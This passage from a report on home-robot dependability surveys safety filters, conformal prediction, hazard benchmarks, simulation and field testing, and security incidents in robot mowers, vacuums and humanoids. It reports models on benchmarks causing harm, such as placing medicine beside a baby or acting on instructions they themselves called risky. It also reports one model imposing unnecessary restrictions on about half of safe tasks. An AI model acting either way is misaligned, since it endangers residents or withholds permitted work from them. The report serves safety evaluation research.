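| 0.82 m | 0 | −1.00 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller commands a steady 0.8 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1.22 metres from the person. It then slows the robot, even if the network has misclassified the person as a coat stand, because the filter uses only the measured distance.

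The guarantee fails if the numbers it assumes are wrong. A robot that is 0.82 metres away and starts braking 0.3 seconds late stops 26 centimetres from the person. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the two collide after about half a second, while the robot is still moving. To allow for a person walking at that speed, the filter would have to start full braking at 1.62 metres instead of 0.82. A robot that brakes this early would get very little done in a narrow kitchen.

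Filters can also conflict with each other. For example, a robot between a hot stove and an approaching toddler may have no command that satisfies both filters.

Most importantly, somebody has to think of each danger in advance and express it as a quantity that the robot can measure. Distance, speed and contact force are fairly easy. An engineer could also define *h* as the distance between a medicine bottle and a baby, but bleach, knives and hot drinks would need their own functions, and a vision model would have to recognise them all. Filters give their firmest guarantees in low-level systems such as collision avoidance. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach that places common-sense reasoning about danger above these systems.

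### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's uncertain answers into a set that contains the right one with a stated probability. Suppose a robot has to work out which object a resident means by "my cup". Engineers collect 99 requests for which they know the right object. They score each request as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right object. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which might be 0.7.

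For a new request, the robot keeps as a candidate every object to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the mug 0.5, the glass 0.35 and the bottle 0.15, the robot asks whether the person wants the mug or the glass. If only one candidate is left, it goes ahead without asking.

The set contains the right object at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often. In general, with *n* examples and an allowed error rate *ε*, the engineers take the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*) rounded up. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies the same idea to translating instructions into temporal logic, a step for which LIMP provides no guarantee.

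The method assumes that new requests resemble the ones the engineers collected. People in a new household may speak differently or own different cups. A software update that replaces the model requires a new calibration. The 90% is an average over all requests. If one request in 20 concerns tablets, a robot could meet the guarantee while getting 93% of the other requests right and only half of the tablet requests.

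Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes a lot of data. The rule for *k* works only if *n* is at least 1/*ε* − 1, so an error rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and one in a million requires about a million. With fewer examples, the robot has to keep every possible object as a candidate and always ask. Conformal prediction therefore seems better for deciding when to ask than for ruling out rare injuries. Its guarantee also does not cover whether the robot will spill the cup.

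### Do models recognise household dangers?

None of these methods gives a robot common sense about danger, so researchers test for it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scenes or questions with a scoring rule. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced an early one, ASIMOV. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can assess the risk of injury, stay within a particular robot's physical limits, and detect danger developing in a video. The common sense it is meant to test includes not handing a hot coffee to a child.

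According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested on ASIMOV-2.0, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* found that small models, and models given less time to compute, typically did worse, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly. In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which, according to Parada, tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain.

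*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises early results from two other benchmarks that place language-model agents in simulated homes. In SafeAgentBench, 450 of the 750 tasks are hazardous, and the first agents refused only 5–10% of those. IS-Bench has 161 scenarios with 388 risks, and it checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right point in the task. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

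### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

The most informative recent test is LBJ-Bench, from *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It has 91 hazardous simulated tabletop scenes and 12 safe ones for comparison. In one hazardous scene, the robot is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should decline them. A program checks after every step whether the harmful situation has occurred.

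Chang and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models in two ways. They asked each model whether an instruction was risky, and they also had it control the robot. Four of the results were:

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused while controlling the robot | Caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
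| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

These figures are for reworded instructions, but the harm rate across all 12 models was nearly the same with plain instructions (37.5% against 37.4%). No model refused more often than the top two. A few weaker models caused less harm, mainly because they failed most of the tasks.

In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's written comments never mentioned the danger or the victim. The worst category was medicine and cleaning products, which the models put next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten in 61.1% of episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which reduces the risk of bumping into the child but not the risk of poisoning. Adding one sentence to remind the models that the people and animals were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%,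 a worthwhile improvement but still far too much harm for a home.

Chang and colleagues also tested eight VLAs, which output only movements and so can decline an instruction only by staying still. They almost never did. The standard version of π0.5 caused harm in 19.0% of episodes. After extra training on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, it completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate rose to 34.6%. A weak controller that causes little harm may therefore cause more as it gets better at completing tasks.

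Refusing isn't always the right response. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets a model ask a question, continue with precautions, recover from a mistake or call a person. The benchmark has 1,632 tasks in 844 visual scenarios, some of them set in homes, and it grades written decisions instead of movements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored best, making fully correct decisions on 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the tasks that show a sequence of events. It never agreed to a harmful goal, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks, and a household might soon switch off a robot that behaved this way.

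### Finishing the job safely

A robot can also finish a harmless task in a dangerous way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives the example of a program that puts a moka pot on the burner but hits another object on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recorded simulator runs for such cases using temporal-logic conditions, including limits on contact force and on disturbing nearby objects. It covers 27 combinations of controller and benchmark. Fifteen controllers completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety condition.

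*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which has 66 basic scenarios, likewise found that unsafe successes remain common. Some of these violations would not hurt anyone, since nudging a bowl may count as one.

### From a benchmark score to a real kitchen

A low score on LBJ-Bench is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a high score is that it is safe, because the hazards are in plain view of the main camera from the start. If a model shuts the microwave door on a visible cat, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the cat is half hidden behind a toaster.

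We could conclude less from a good score. If a robot caused no harm in any of the 91 hazardous scenes, its harm rate in similar scenes could still be about 3%. The scenes are also not a random sample of kitchens, because the researchers chose hazards they could build in a simulator with rigid objects and no heat. This excluded gas leaks and burning clothes. The benchmark also counts reaching a dangerous arrangement as harm, whether or not an injury would follow. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about IS-Bench, where "safe" means safe on the benchmark's list of tasks in its simulator.

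Estimating a household's risk from a benchmark score also requires knowing how often dangerous situations come up. Suppose a family makes 20 requests a day, and one in 1,000 leads to a scene like those in LBJ-Bench. With a harm rate of 23.8% in such scenes, the robot would cause harm about 1.7 times a year. If only one request in 100,000 leads to such a scene, it would cause harm about once in 58 years. Only observation of robots in real homes can show which estimate is closer.

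## How are home robots tested in simulation and with people?

To find dangers before a robot hurts customers, engineers test it in simulation first, then in a laboratory, and only then among residents. A simulator can run thousands of cases, far more than a trial with people, but it gets some of the physics wrong. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, which Webster, Western and colleagues posted in 2016 and published in 2020, combines simulation, trials with people and model checking.

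In corroborative verification and validation, a team writes one list of requirements and checks it using model checking, simulation and experiments with the real robot. If the results disagree, the model may misrepresent the robot, a programmer may have mistranslated a requirement, or a tool may have a bug. The team looks for the cause, corrects it and checks again.

### The handover experiment

The researchers tried this on BERT 2, the robot whose handovers they modelled in PRISM. In the task, a person and the robot assemble a table. BERT 2 picks up a part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers, looks at the part and pulls gently. BERT 2 should let go only if its sensors detect the person's gaze, a hand on the part and a pull. The requirements included:

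- At least 95% of handovers succeed (for a factory), or at least 60% (for a research prototype).
- If the person is ready, the robot lets go. If not, it doesn't.
- The robot starts at restricted speed.
- Within 10 cm of the person, the robot's hand moves at less than 250 millimetres per second.

The first formal model gave a success rate of almost 100%. It included sensor errors, but the robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds and could not drop the part. In the simulator, which ran the robot's real control code with a simulated human head and hand, the robot sometimes dropped the part, and only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded.

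Because the formal model and the simulator gave different results, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the part 100 times. The robot dropped the part three times, which was more often than the formal model predicted and less often than the simulator predicted. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In seven of the failures the pressure sensor didn't detect a gentle pull, in three the motion tracking lost the part, and in two the robot dropped it.

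The researchers gave the simulator more realistic masses, materials and motor limits, lowered the minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1, and added tracking errors. The formal model had wrongly applied the sensor failure rates to every reading, which let the robot try again after a failure, whereas the trials had counted failures per handover.

| Check | Handovers that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| First formal model | 99.9995% |
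| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Corrected simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

The researchers had fitted the simulator and the formal model to the failure rates from the trials, so the close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it seems. The trials alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which is enough to conclude that the robot misses the factory requirement.

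The extra methods were more useful for finding faults. In one of the 500 simulations, the control code crashed because the motion planner didn't respond in time. If the real robot crashes equally often, 100 trials would have an 18% chance of including a crash. The robot failed the speed requirement in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations, so the researchers recommended limiting its speed when it resets.

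One disagreement between the simulation and the trials came from the wording of a requirement. "If the person is ready, the robot lets go" passed all 446 simulated checks but failed in 10 of 98 trials. The simulator's checking program defined "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

This was a manufacturing task, and eight of the ten volunteers had robotics experience. They all practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and none had a disability that would affect the handover. The 88% figure therefore does not carry over to a home, although the method does. The most common failure was that volunteers pulled too gently, and a frail person reaching for a cup may well pull more gently than they did. A more sensitive threshold would help, but the robot might then let go of a mug of tea when someone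 only brushed against it.

### How engineers produce simulated tests

A simulated test needs a value for everything the robot doesn't control, such as where the person stands and when they reach out. Random testing picks these values at random. It is easy to set up, but in a test where the robot hands over a cup, it wastes many runs on simulated people who pull at the cup before the robot has picked it up. Engineers can add constraints, for example that the person pulls only after the robot holds out the cup, with a force between 1 and 15 newtons.

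In model-based testing, the engineer chooses a situation to test and uses a model checker to try to prove that it can never occur. Any counterexample is a sequence of events that leads to that situation. In the handover study, the researchers used a model checker called UPPAAL to find human actions that should end with the robot letting go. They then filled in details such as the robot's starting pose and the force of the pull.

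A program can also search for failures. It scores each run by how close the robot came to failing, for instance by the smallest gap between the tea and the rim of the cup. If the gap shrinks when the robot crosses a door threshold, the program tries higher thresholds and faster speeds until the tea spills. This finds failures much faster than random testing, but the share of runs that fail doesn't measure how often the robot would spill tea in a home, because the program picks the hard cases.

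*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) recommends testing in many computer-generated scenes rather than a close copy of one real room, because developers can easily tune a controller to the copy. Gemma's results in *HomeLoop* support this, as its success rate on hazards alone fell from 71% in the main house to 47% outside it. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead vary one thing at a time in 200 simulated household tasks: the object's colour, its position, the wording of the request or the room. If the robot fails after a change, the developers have a good idea why.

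### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant cases that a set of tests reaches. Software engineers often measure it as the share of program lines that the tests run. This works for written rules like the Care-O-bot's but reveals little about how thoroughly a learned controller has been tested, because the controller runs the same code whether the camera shows an empty floor or a cat.

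Another measure is how often the tests triggered each requirement. In the handover trials, the volunteers were always ready, so they never triggered the rule against letting go too early. The simulations triggered it 53 times. The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, so only the trials tested the speed limit at close range. A test report should list such gaps, because a requirement that was never triggered will also show no failures.

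Engineers can also count how many combinations of circumstances their tests cover. If a robot has to deal with five kinds of resident (such as a wheelchair user or a child), four floor surfaces, three light levels and three levels of liquid in the cup, there are 180 combinations. Random testing would need about 1,040 runs on average to reach them all. Covering every pair of circumstances at least once takes only 20 well-chosen runs, but these may miss a failure that requires three circumstances at once. Even full coverage includes only the circumstances the engineers listed, so it leaves out a dog if nobody thought to list one.

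### Does simulated success predict real success?

Researchers usually check how well simulation predicts real performance by testing the same controllers in both settings and reporting the correlation, *r*. A value of 1 means that simulated and real results rise and fall together perfectly, though their levels may differ, as they would if the simulator halved every success rate.

For picking up objects, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.96 between results in its simulated homes and results in 752 real trials. It had fewer real trials and weaker evidence for opening and closing things. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) then covered cluttered scenes, and *X2Real* (2026) compared general handling tasks with precision tasks. Peng and colleagues measured both safety and success, using three controllers on a real arm.

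| Study | What the researchers compared | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Picking up objects in clutter | 0.79 |
| *X2Real* | General tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | The same, plus three precision tasks | 0.74 |
| Peng and colleagues | Task success | 0.91 |
| Peng and colleagues | Safety violations | 0.09 |

Simulation therefore seems good at ranking controllers on simple tasks. It is worse at predicting their actual success rates, which it can underestimate or overestimate. In *GSWorld* (2025), a controller succeeded in 55% of real attempts but 43.5% of simulated ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which uses a simulator learned from data, found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. The error on a single task can be large. In *X2Real*, a robot placed glasses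 on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation.

Some of these correlations are based on very few data points. The correlation of 0.79 comes from five controllers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99.

Peng and colleagues compared 12 matched conditions, with 30 runs each in simulation and on the real arm. Simulation ranked the controllers correctly by how often they finished the task safely, but its rates of safety violations, the result that matters most for a home, showed no relation to the real ones. The evidence is limited, since with 12 points the true correlation could be as high as about 0.6. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only roughly, and a person judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones.

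Even so, the same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in simulation and on the real arm. In both, one controller knocked an object over before opening a drawer. For now, simulation seems useful for discovering what can go wrong, but unreliable for estimating how often it will.

### From test homes to long stays

In an instrumented test home, such as the Robot House or the apartment where Cavallo and colleagues tested ASTRO, researchers can repeat a situation and record it with sensors that don't belong to the robot. Separate sensors matter because a robot that underestimates its own speed could pass a speed check while moving too fast. In the handover trials, the speed and distance checks relied on BERT 2's own sensing, which the researchers advise against for a real assessment.

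A test home is a single home that the robot's developers know well, so some developers also test their robots in unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from the American company Figure, whose humanoids were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. These results are the company's own, but the number of homes is unusually large. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed six household tasks in February and found that robots had been shown to do only two of them, laundry folding and tidying, in new homes.

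Short visits also miss problems that build up slowly. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that teams on long stays log every failed docking, lost network connection and clock error, and how long the robot takes to recover. Long stays can also show whether people still use the robot once the novelty has worn off.

In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a social robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. The robot was supposed to lead a session of mental exercises on its own each day. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, more than is typical when family carers lead this therapy, but relatives often had to help start a session.

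Whether that help counts as a failure depends on the definition. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tests robots in continuous one-hour runs, records an intervention whenever the robot can't continue without outside help, either because it has run out of time or because an operator has stopped it. By that standard, a session that a relative had to help start was not fully autonomous. A missed session is harder to classify because the person may not have felt like doing it, so researchers should record why sessions were missed as well as how many.

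*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-day study in the home of a man with quadriplegia. He steered a mobile robot with muscle signals from his forearms, and the robot helped him navigate and avoid collisions. The 11 tasks included drinking and opening doors. The team adjusted the system for the first five days and kept its configuration unchanged for the remaining seven, so that the results would describe a single system.

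Unintended movements were rare and usually small, but a researcher retrained the software that read the muscle signals whenever it got worse, typically twice a day. A household without a resident researcher would have needed another way to retrain it, and a one-hour demonstration would not have revealed that need.

Failures were more frequent in longer field tests, in which a wheeled robot carried items through doors and lifts in an elderly-care facility and an office building. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the robot completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other, or 17 failures in 119 runs overall.

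Residents' opinions can't replace such a log. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), people who used a therapy robot at home rated its usability 87.5 out of 100 despite technical difficulties.

### A test plan for a robot that carries hot drinks

Suppose a company wants its robot to carry tea from the kitchen to a person in an armchair. The plan below makes the tests more realistic and more dangerous one step at a time. The thresholds are illustrative.

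| Stage | Question | Drink | What stops progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking | Do the rules ever let the robot carry a cup without a lid, or let go too early? | None | A counterexample that could happen in a home |
| Simulation | Which floors, fill levels and interruptions cause spills? | Simulated | A spill without a known cause, or a requirement that no test has triggered |
| Laboratory, no people nearby | Do real cups and lids behave as the simulator predicts? | Cold, then hot | More than 1 spill in 300 trips, or a new kind of failure |
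| Test home with adult volunteers | Do people take the cup as the designers expect? | Cold | Any release before the person has a firm hold |
| Ten unfamiliar homes, staff present | Does the robot cope with other rugs, cups and pets? | Cold | A clearly higher failure rate than in the test home |
| Month-long stays in ten homes | Does it keep working without engineers? | Lukewarm, with a lid | A rising failure rate, or frequent rescues by residents |
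| First hot drinks at home, staff present | Do the lid and the temperature limit protect people? | Hot, with a lid | Any leak onto a person |

A robot with a current learned controller would probably not get past the simulation stage. In one group of tasks, Peng and colleagues required the robot to close a jar before lifting it. Their best controller obeyed all the safety rules in only 73.5% of the runs in which it touched the objects. They rightly excluded the other runs, because a robot that never touches the jar can't spill anything.

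The laboratory stage can test a specific prediction. When a robot brakes at *a*, the liquid rises at the front of the cup by about *ra*/*g*, where *r* is now the cup's radius and *g* is gravity (9.8 m/s²). In a cup with a radius of 4 cm, braking at 1 m/s² raises the tea by 4 mm, or up to about 8 mm if the braking starts suddenly and the tea sloshes. An emergency stop at 4 m/s² could raise it by more than 3 cm, so a robot that stops to avoid hitting a toddler could spill tea on the child unless the cup has a lid. If real cups spill under much gentler braking than predicted, the team should correct the simulator and repeat the simulated tests before inviting volunteers.

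The visits to unfamiliar homes should use open cups of cold water. In the home case study in *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), a four-legged robot fetched a bottle of water for a person with limited mobility. That tests whether a robot can find and grip a drink, but if the bottle is capped, it doesn't test whether the robot can carry a drink without spilling it.

If each of the ten households asks for four drinks a day during the long stays, the robots make 1,200 trips in a month. Even if they spill nothing, the true spill rate could still be 0.25%, or between three and four spills a year in each home. The company can't realistically run enough trips to rule this out, so it also has to make spills less harmful by using a lid that stays on when the cup falls and limiting the drink's temperature.

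### What ethics rules keep out of trials

University researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee before they involve volunteers, as they did for BERT 2's handovers. Participants have to give informed consent and be free to leave, and parents have to consent for children. The risk to participants must also be reasonable, so no committee would let researchers pour hot tea over someone to see how the robot responds, or leave a confused person alone with an untested robot that carries hot tea.

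These rules do allow vulnerable people to take part when a mistake is unlikely to injure them, as in the dementia study. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a robot that gave reminders on its own for about four days in each of eight family homes. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a university laboratory's robot, which prompts a man with dementia to exercise, eat lunch and drink water. A robot that brought him boiling water would need much stronger evidence of safety before it was tested with him.

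As a result, early trials of a hot-drink robot use healthy adults instead of the people it could hurt most. Participants' right to leave also affects the results, because households that find the robot annoying or frightening may drop out, and the remaining ones then make it look better than it is. Researchers should report who left and why.

Strict rules can shift some of the risk from volunteers, who are supervised, to customers, who aren't. This is a good reason to allow closely supervised trials with frail people once the earlier stages have gone well, but not to skip those stages. Crash-test dummies and simulated toddlers can provide some of the missing evidence, but simulation has so far been least convincing at predicting how often a robot does something unsafe. Until there is better evidence, a company could sell the robot only for use with lidded drinks in homes without small children.

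## How do network connections, updates and remote operators affect dependability?

Simulation and trials estimate how often a robot has accidental failures, such as spills, while it runs one version of its software. They do not cover the risks created by a link to the maker's servers, which the robots that customers buy usually have. The link lets the maker replace the software overnight and may let an employee look through the cameras. An intruder who finds a weakness may be able to do both.

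Researchers have studied these risks less than collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer deal with cybersecurity.

### How an intruder causes a physical failure

Because a home robot has motors, a loss of integrity or confidentiality can have physical consequences. In *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023) point out that attacks can damage a robot's function, safety and reliability as well as expose data.

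If an intruder changes the medicine time in a robot's schedule from five o'clock to eight, the altered entry is a fault that leads to a missed reminder, even if the robot's rules are flawless. A proof like the one for the Care-O-bot doesn't rule this out, because in its model only the rules and the house can change the robot's state.

An intruder who reads a leaked password can use it to give the robot commands. Leaked video and floor plans may also show a burglar when the house is empty. If a household accepted a camera on the condition that no stranger watches, a leak is a failure of the service even if the robot never moves.

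Intruders can also make many robots fail at once. If each of 1,000 robots has a 0.1% chance of missing its medication reminder on a given day, and the failures are independent, about one household a day misses a dose. Someone with a password that works on every robot could turn off the reminders on all 1,000 on the same evening. Even a record of millions of hours of safe operation is very little help in estimating how likely that is.

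### Incidents in mowers, vacuums and humanoids

The clearest example of physical risk involves yard robots made by Yarbo. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that he could take control of them over the internet. TechSpot put the number of robots at about 11,000. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), they all shared one administrator password and had a remote access channel that owners could neither see nor properly control. An intruder could get locations, email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords, watch through the cameras, and re-arm the mower after someone had pressed the emergency stop.

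Makris demonstrated this from Germany on a mower in the United States, with a journalist in its path. Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, writes that the machine "ran me over", but the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) records a near miss. In either case, the emergency stop is the most worrying part, because if software can cancel it, so can anyone who controls the software. A stop button would avoid this weakness if it cut power to the motors through its own wiring and only a person at the robot could reset it.

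Yarbo (2026) accepted that the core findings were accurate, disabled the remote channel and reset the passwords. In a second phase, it gave each robot its own credentials and restricted users to robots they own or have permission to use. The company says the key improvements are now in place, but owners have to install the new firmware and app to get all of them. Its co-founder also promised Hollister that customers would decide whether to have the remote access feature installed.

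A security flaw in the DJI Romo, a robot vacuum with cameras and microphones, exposed people's homes, though no one was hurt. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his own Romo with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers also gave him access to roughly 7,000 others in 24 countries, potentially including live video, sound and floor plans (DroneDJ, *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*, 2026).

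DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that DJI had already found the problem in an internal review in late January, that automatic updates fully resolved it, and that the company saw no evidence of misuse. DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries. techyes (2026) reported that by late February DJI had fixed a second flaw, which let someone watch a Romo's video without its PIN, and that it expected to finish fixing a more serious one within a month.

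A flaw in Shark robot vacuums potentially affected many more homes. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that someone with the credentials from one robot could access other robots' camera feeds, maps and Wi-Fi passwords. In 24 hours, a researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one server region, and about 674,000 devices responded to a test command. The maker, SharkNinja, acknowledged the report in March but had not fixed the flaw when the researcher published it on 13 July, according to CyberInsider (2026). SharkNinja fixed the flaw a week later and told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

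In both the Romo and Shark flaws, the servers checked that a request came from a genuine customer or robot, but didn't properly check which robots the sender was allowed to reach. Testing a single vacuum in a single home would never reveal this, because the fault only shows up with at least two owners.

Humanoids have had similar problems. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a wireless flaw in two humanoids and two robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw gave an intruder complete control and allowed one infected robot to infect others nearby. Unitree said within days that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). In August 2026 another researcher disclosed two more flaws in the EDU version of one of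 those humanoids, the G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree had corrected an ownership check on its servers in July, but that no firmware version had been confirmed to fix the robot itself.

These cases were found because somebody happened to look, so we can't use them to estimate what share of home robots is insecure. A test by two South Korean agencies is slightly better evidence. The agencies examined six popular robot vacuums and found weak protection in three, including one whose camera an intruder could switch on remotely, according to ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*. Six models are too few for a reliable percentage, but the problem is clearly not limited to one manufacturer.

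### When an employee drives the robot

Some companies give their staff a view into the home as part of the service. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoid robots to clean homes for $30 an hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported in December that a person still operates each robot from a central location, with help from AI.

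KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* describes the terms of Tau's cleaning service. One operator sees the live video throughout the visit. Supervisors and support staff can see footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and engineers and some contractors also have access. The robot enters bedrooms and bathrooms only if the customer chooses this when booking, and its microphones are off. Customers can't refuse the recording, and Tau uses the footage, which includes unblurred faces, to train its models. Customers can ask Tau to delete the footage, but Tau can't remove its influence from models already trained on it.

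1X offers NEO owners more control. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners use an app to decide when an operator may take over, and can blur people and mark areas as off limits. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* also says that staff drive NEO only on request. Gatsby, another cleaning service in San Francisco, had not fully explained what its operators can see or whether it stores video, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

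People already let cleaners and electricians into their homes, and defenders of remote operation reasonably compare an operator's live view to such a visit. But a cleaner doesn't normally film the visit and keep the recording indefinitely. Consent is also difficult in a shared home, because the person who books the robot may agree on behalf of a visiting grandchild, or a husband with dementia who doesn't understand that somebody is watching.

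A remote operator also makes it unclear what "autonomous" means. 1X advertises that NEO works autonomously by default and that a "1X Expert" can guide it through chores it can't do alone. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. Both statements can be true if the robot can do very few chores alone. A buyer therefore needs a list of the chores the robot does alone, with a success rate for each.

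Counting interventions works when an operator occasionally rescues a robot, but it isn't enough for a service like Tau's. The company's chief executive told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that mostly humans direct where the robot vacuums. If a person chooses every destination and software moves the arms, there are no separate interventions to count. Tau could instead report what share of the working time an operator spent giving commands, how many robots each operator handled, and how the robot performed with the operator disconnected.

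The share of jobs a robot completes without remote help matters most for dependability. Suppose two robots both complete 98% of their jobs with help, but one completes 90% alone and the other 20%. A household couldn't tell them apart until the network failed and remote operators could no longer help.

Remote operators can't replace safety functions on the robot. Tau's staff watch to prevent people and robots from getting too close. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.6 seconds to react and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 0.5 metres before it begins to brake. The robot therefore needs its own collision avoidance that keeps working when the operator's screen freezes.

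### A lost connection at five o'clock

Suppose the router fails while a robot is on its way to the living room to give the five o'clock medicine reminder, and the connection returns at 5:40. Whether the robot gives the reminder on time depends on where the designers stored the schedule.

| Time | Only the server has the schedule | The robot has its own copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4:59 | The server sends the reminder and records it as given. The robot sets off. | The robot sets off. |
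| 5:00 | The router fails. The robot stops in the hall. | The router fails. The robot continues with its own map and sensors. |
| 5:01 | Nobody hears anything. | The robot gives the reminder. The person takes the tablet and presses "taken" on the screen. |
| 5:15 | The server's record still shows a successful reminder. | The server has no confirmation, so it tells the person's daughter that the result is unknown. |
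| 5:40 | The robot reconnects and waits for its next job. | The robot reports that the person took the tablet at 5:01, and the server updates the daughter. |

The first design misplaces the flag, as the faulty medicine reminder did, because the server records success before anyone has heard the message. Resending the message would solve this, but if the outage lasted until midnight, the person could hear a five o'clock reminder then and take the tablet too close to the next dose. Each reminder therefore needs an expiry time. The alert should also say "unknown" rather than "missed", because a daughter who read "missed" might phone and persuade her mother to take a second tablet.

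A local copy also improves availability. Suppose the robot works 99.9% of the time, the home's internet connection 99.5% and the server 99.9%. If they fail independently, a daily reminder that needs all three is available 99.3% of the time (0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999), and the person misses two or three a year. A daily reminder that needs only the robot fails about once in three years.

For jobs that need the network, the robot must detect a lost connection and reach a safe state on its own. The server can send a short signal ten times a second, and the robot can treat the connection as lost if no signal arrives for half a second. A shorter limit would make the robot react sooner, but it would also cause more unnecessary stops on poor Wi-Fi.

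The right safe state depends on the job. Tau's operators can make a robot lie down on the floor, which seems sensible in a supervised cleaning session, but a frail person could trip over a robot lying in front of their armchair. In the hall, the robot should move to the wall and leave a light on. If it is holding a hot drink, it should first put it down somewhere stable.

### Updates and the evidence they void

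Test results apply to the version engineers tested. If a robot has carried 1,200 drinks without a spill and an update then retrains its controller, the count of spill-free trips restarts at zero.

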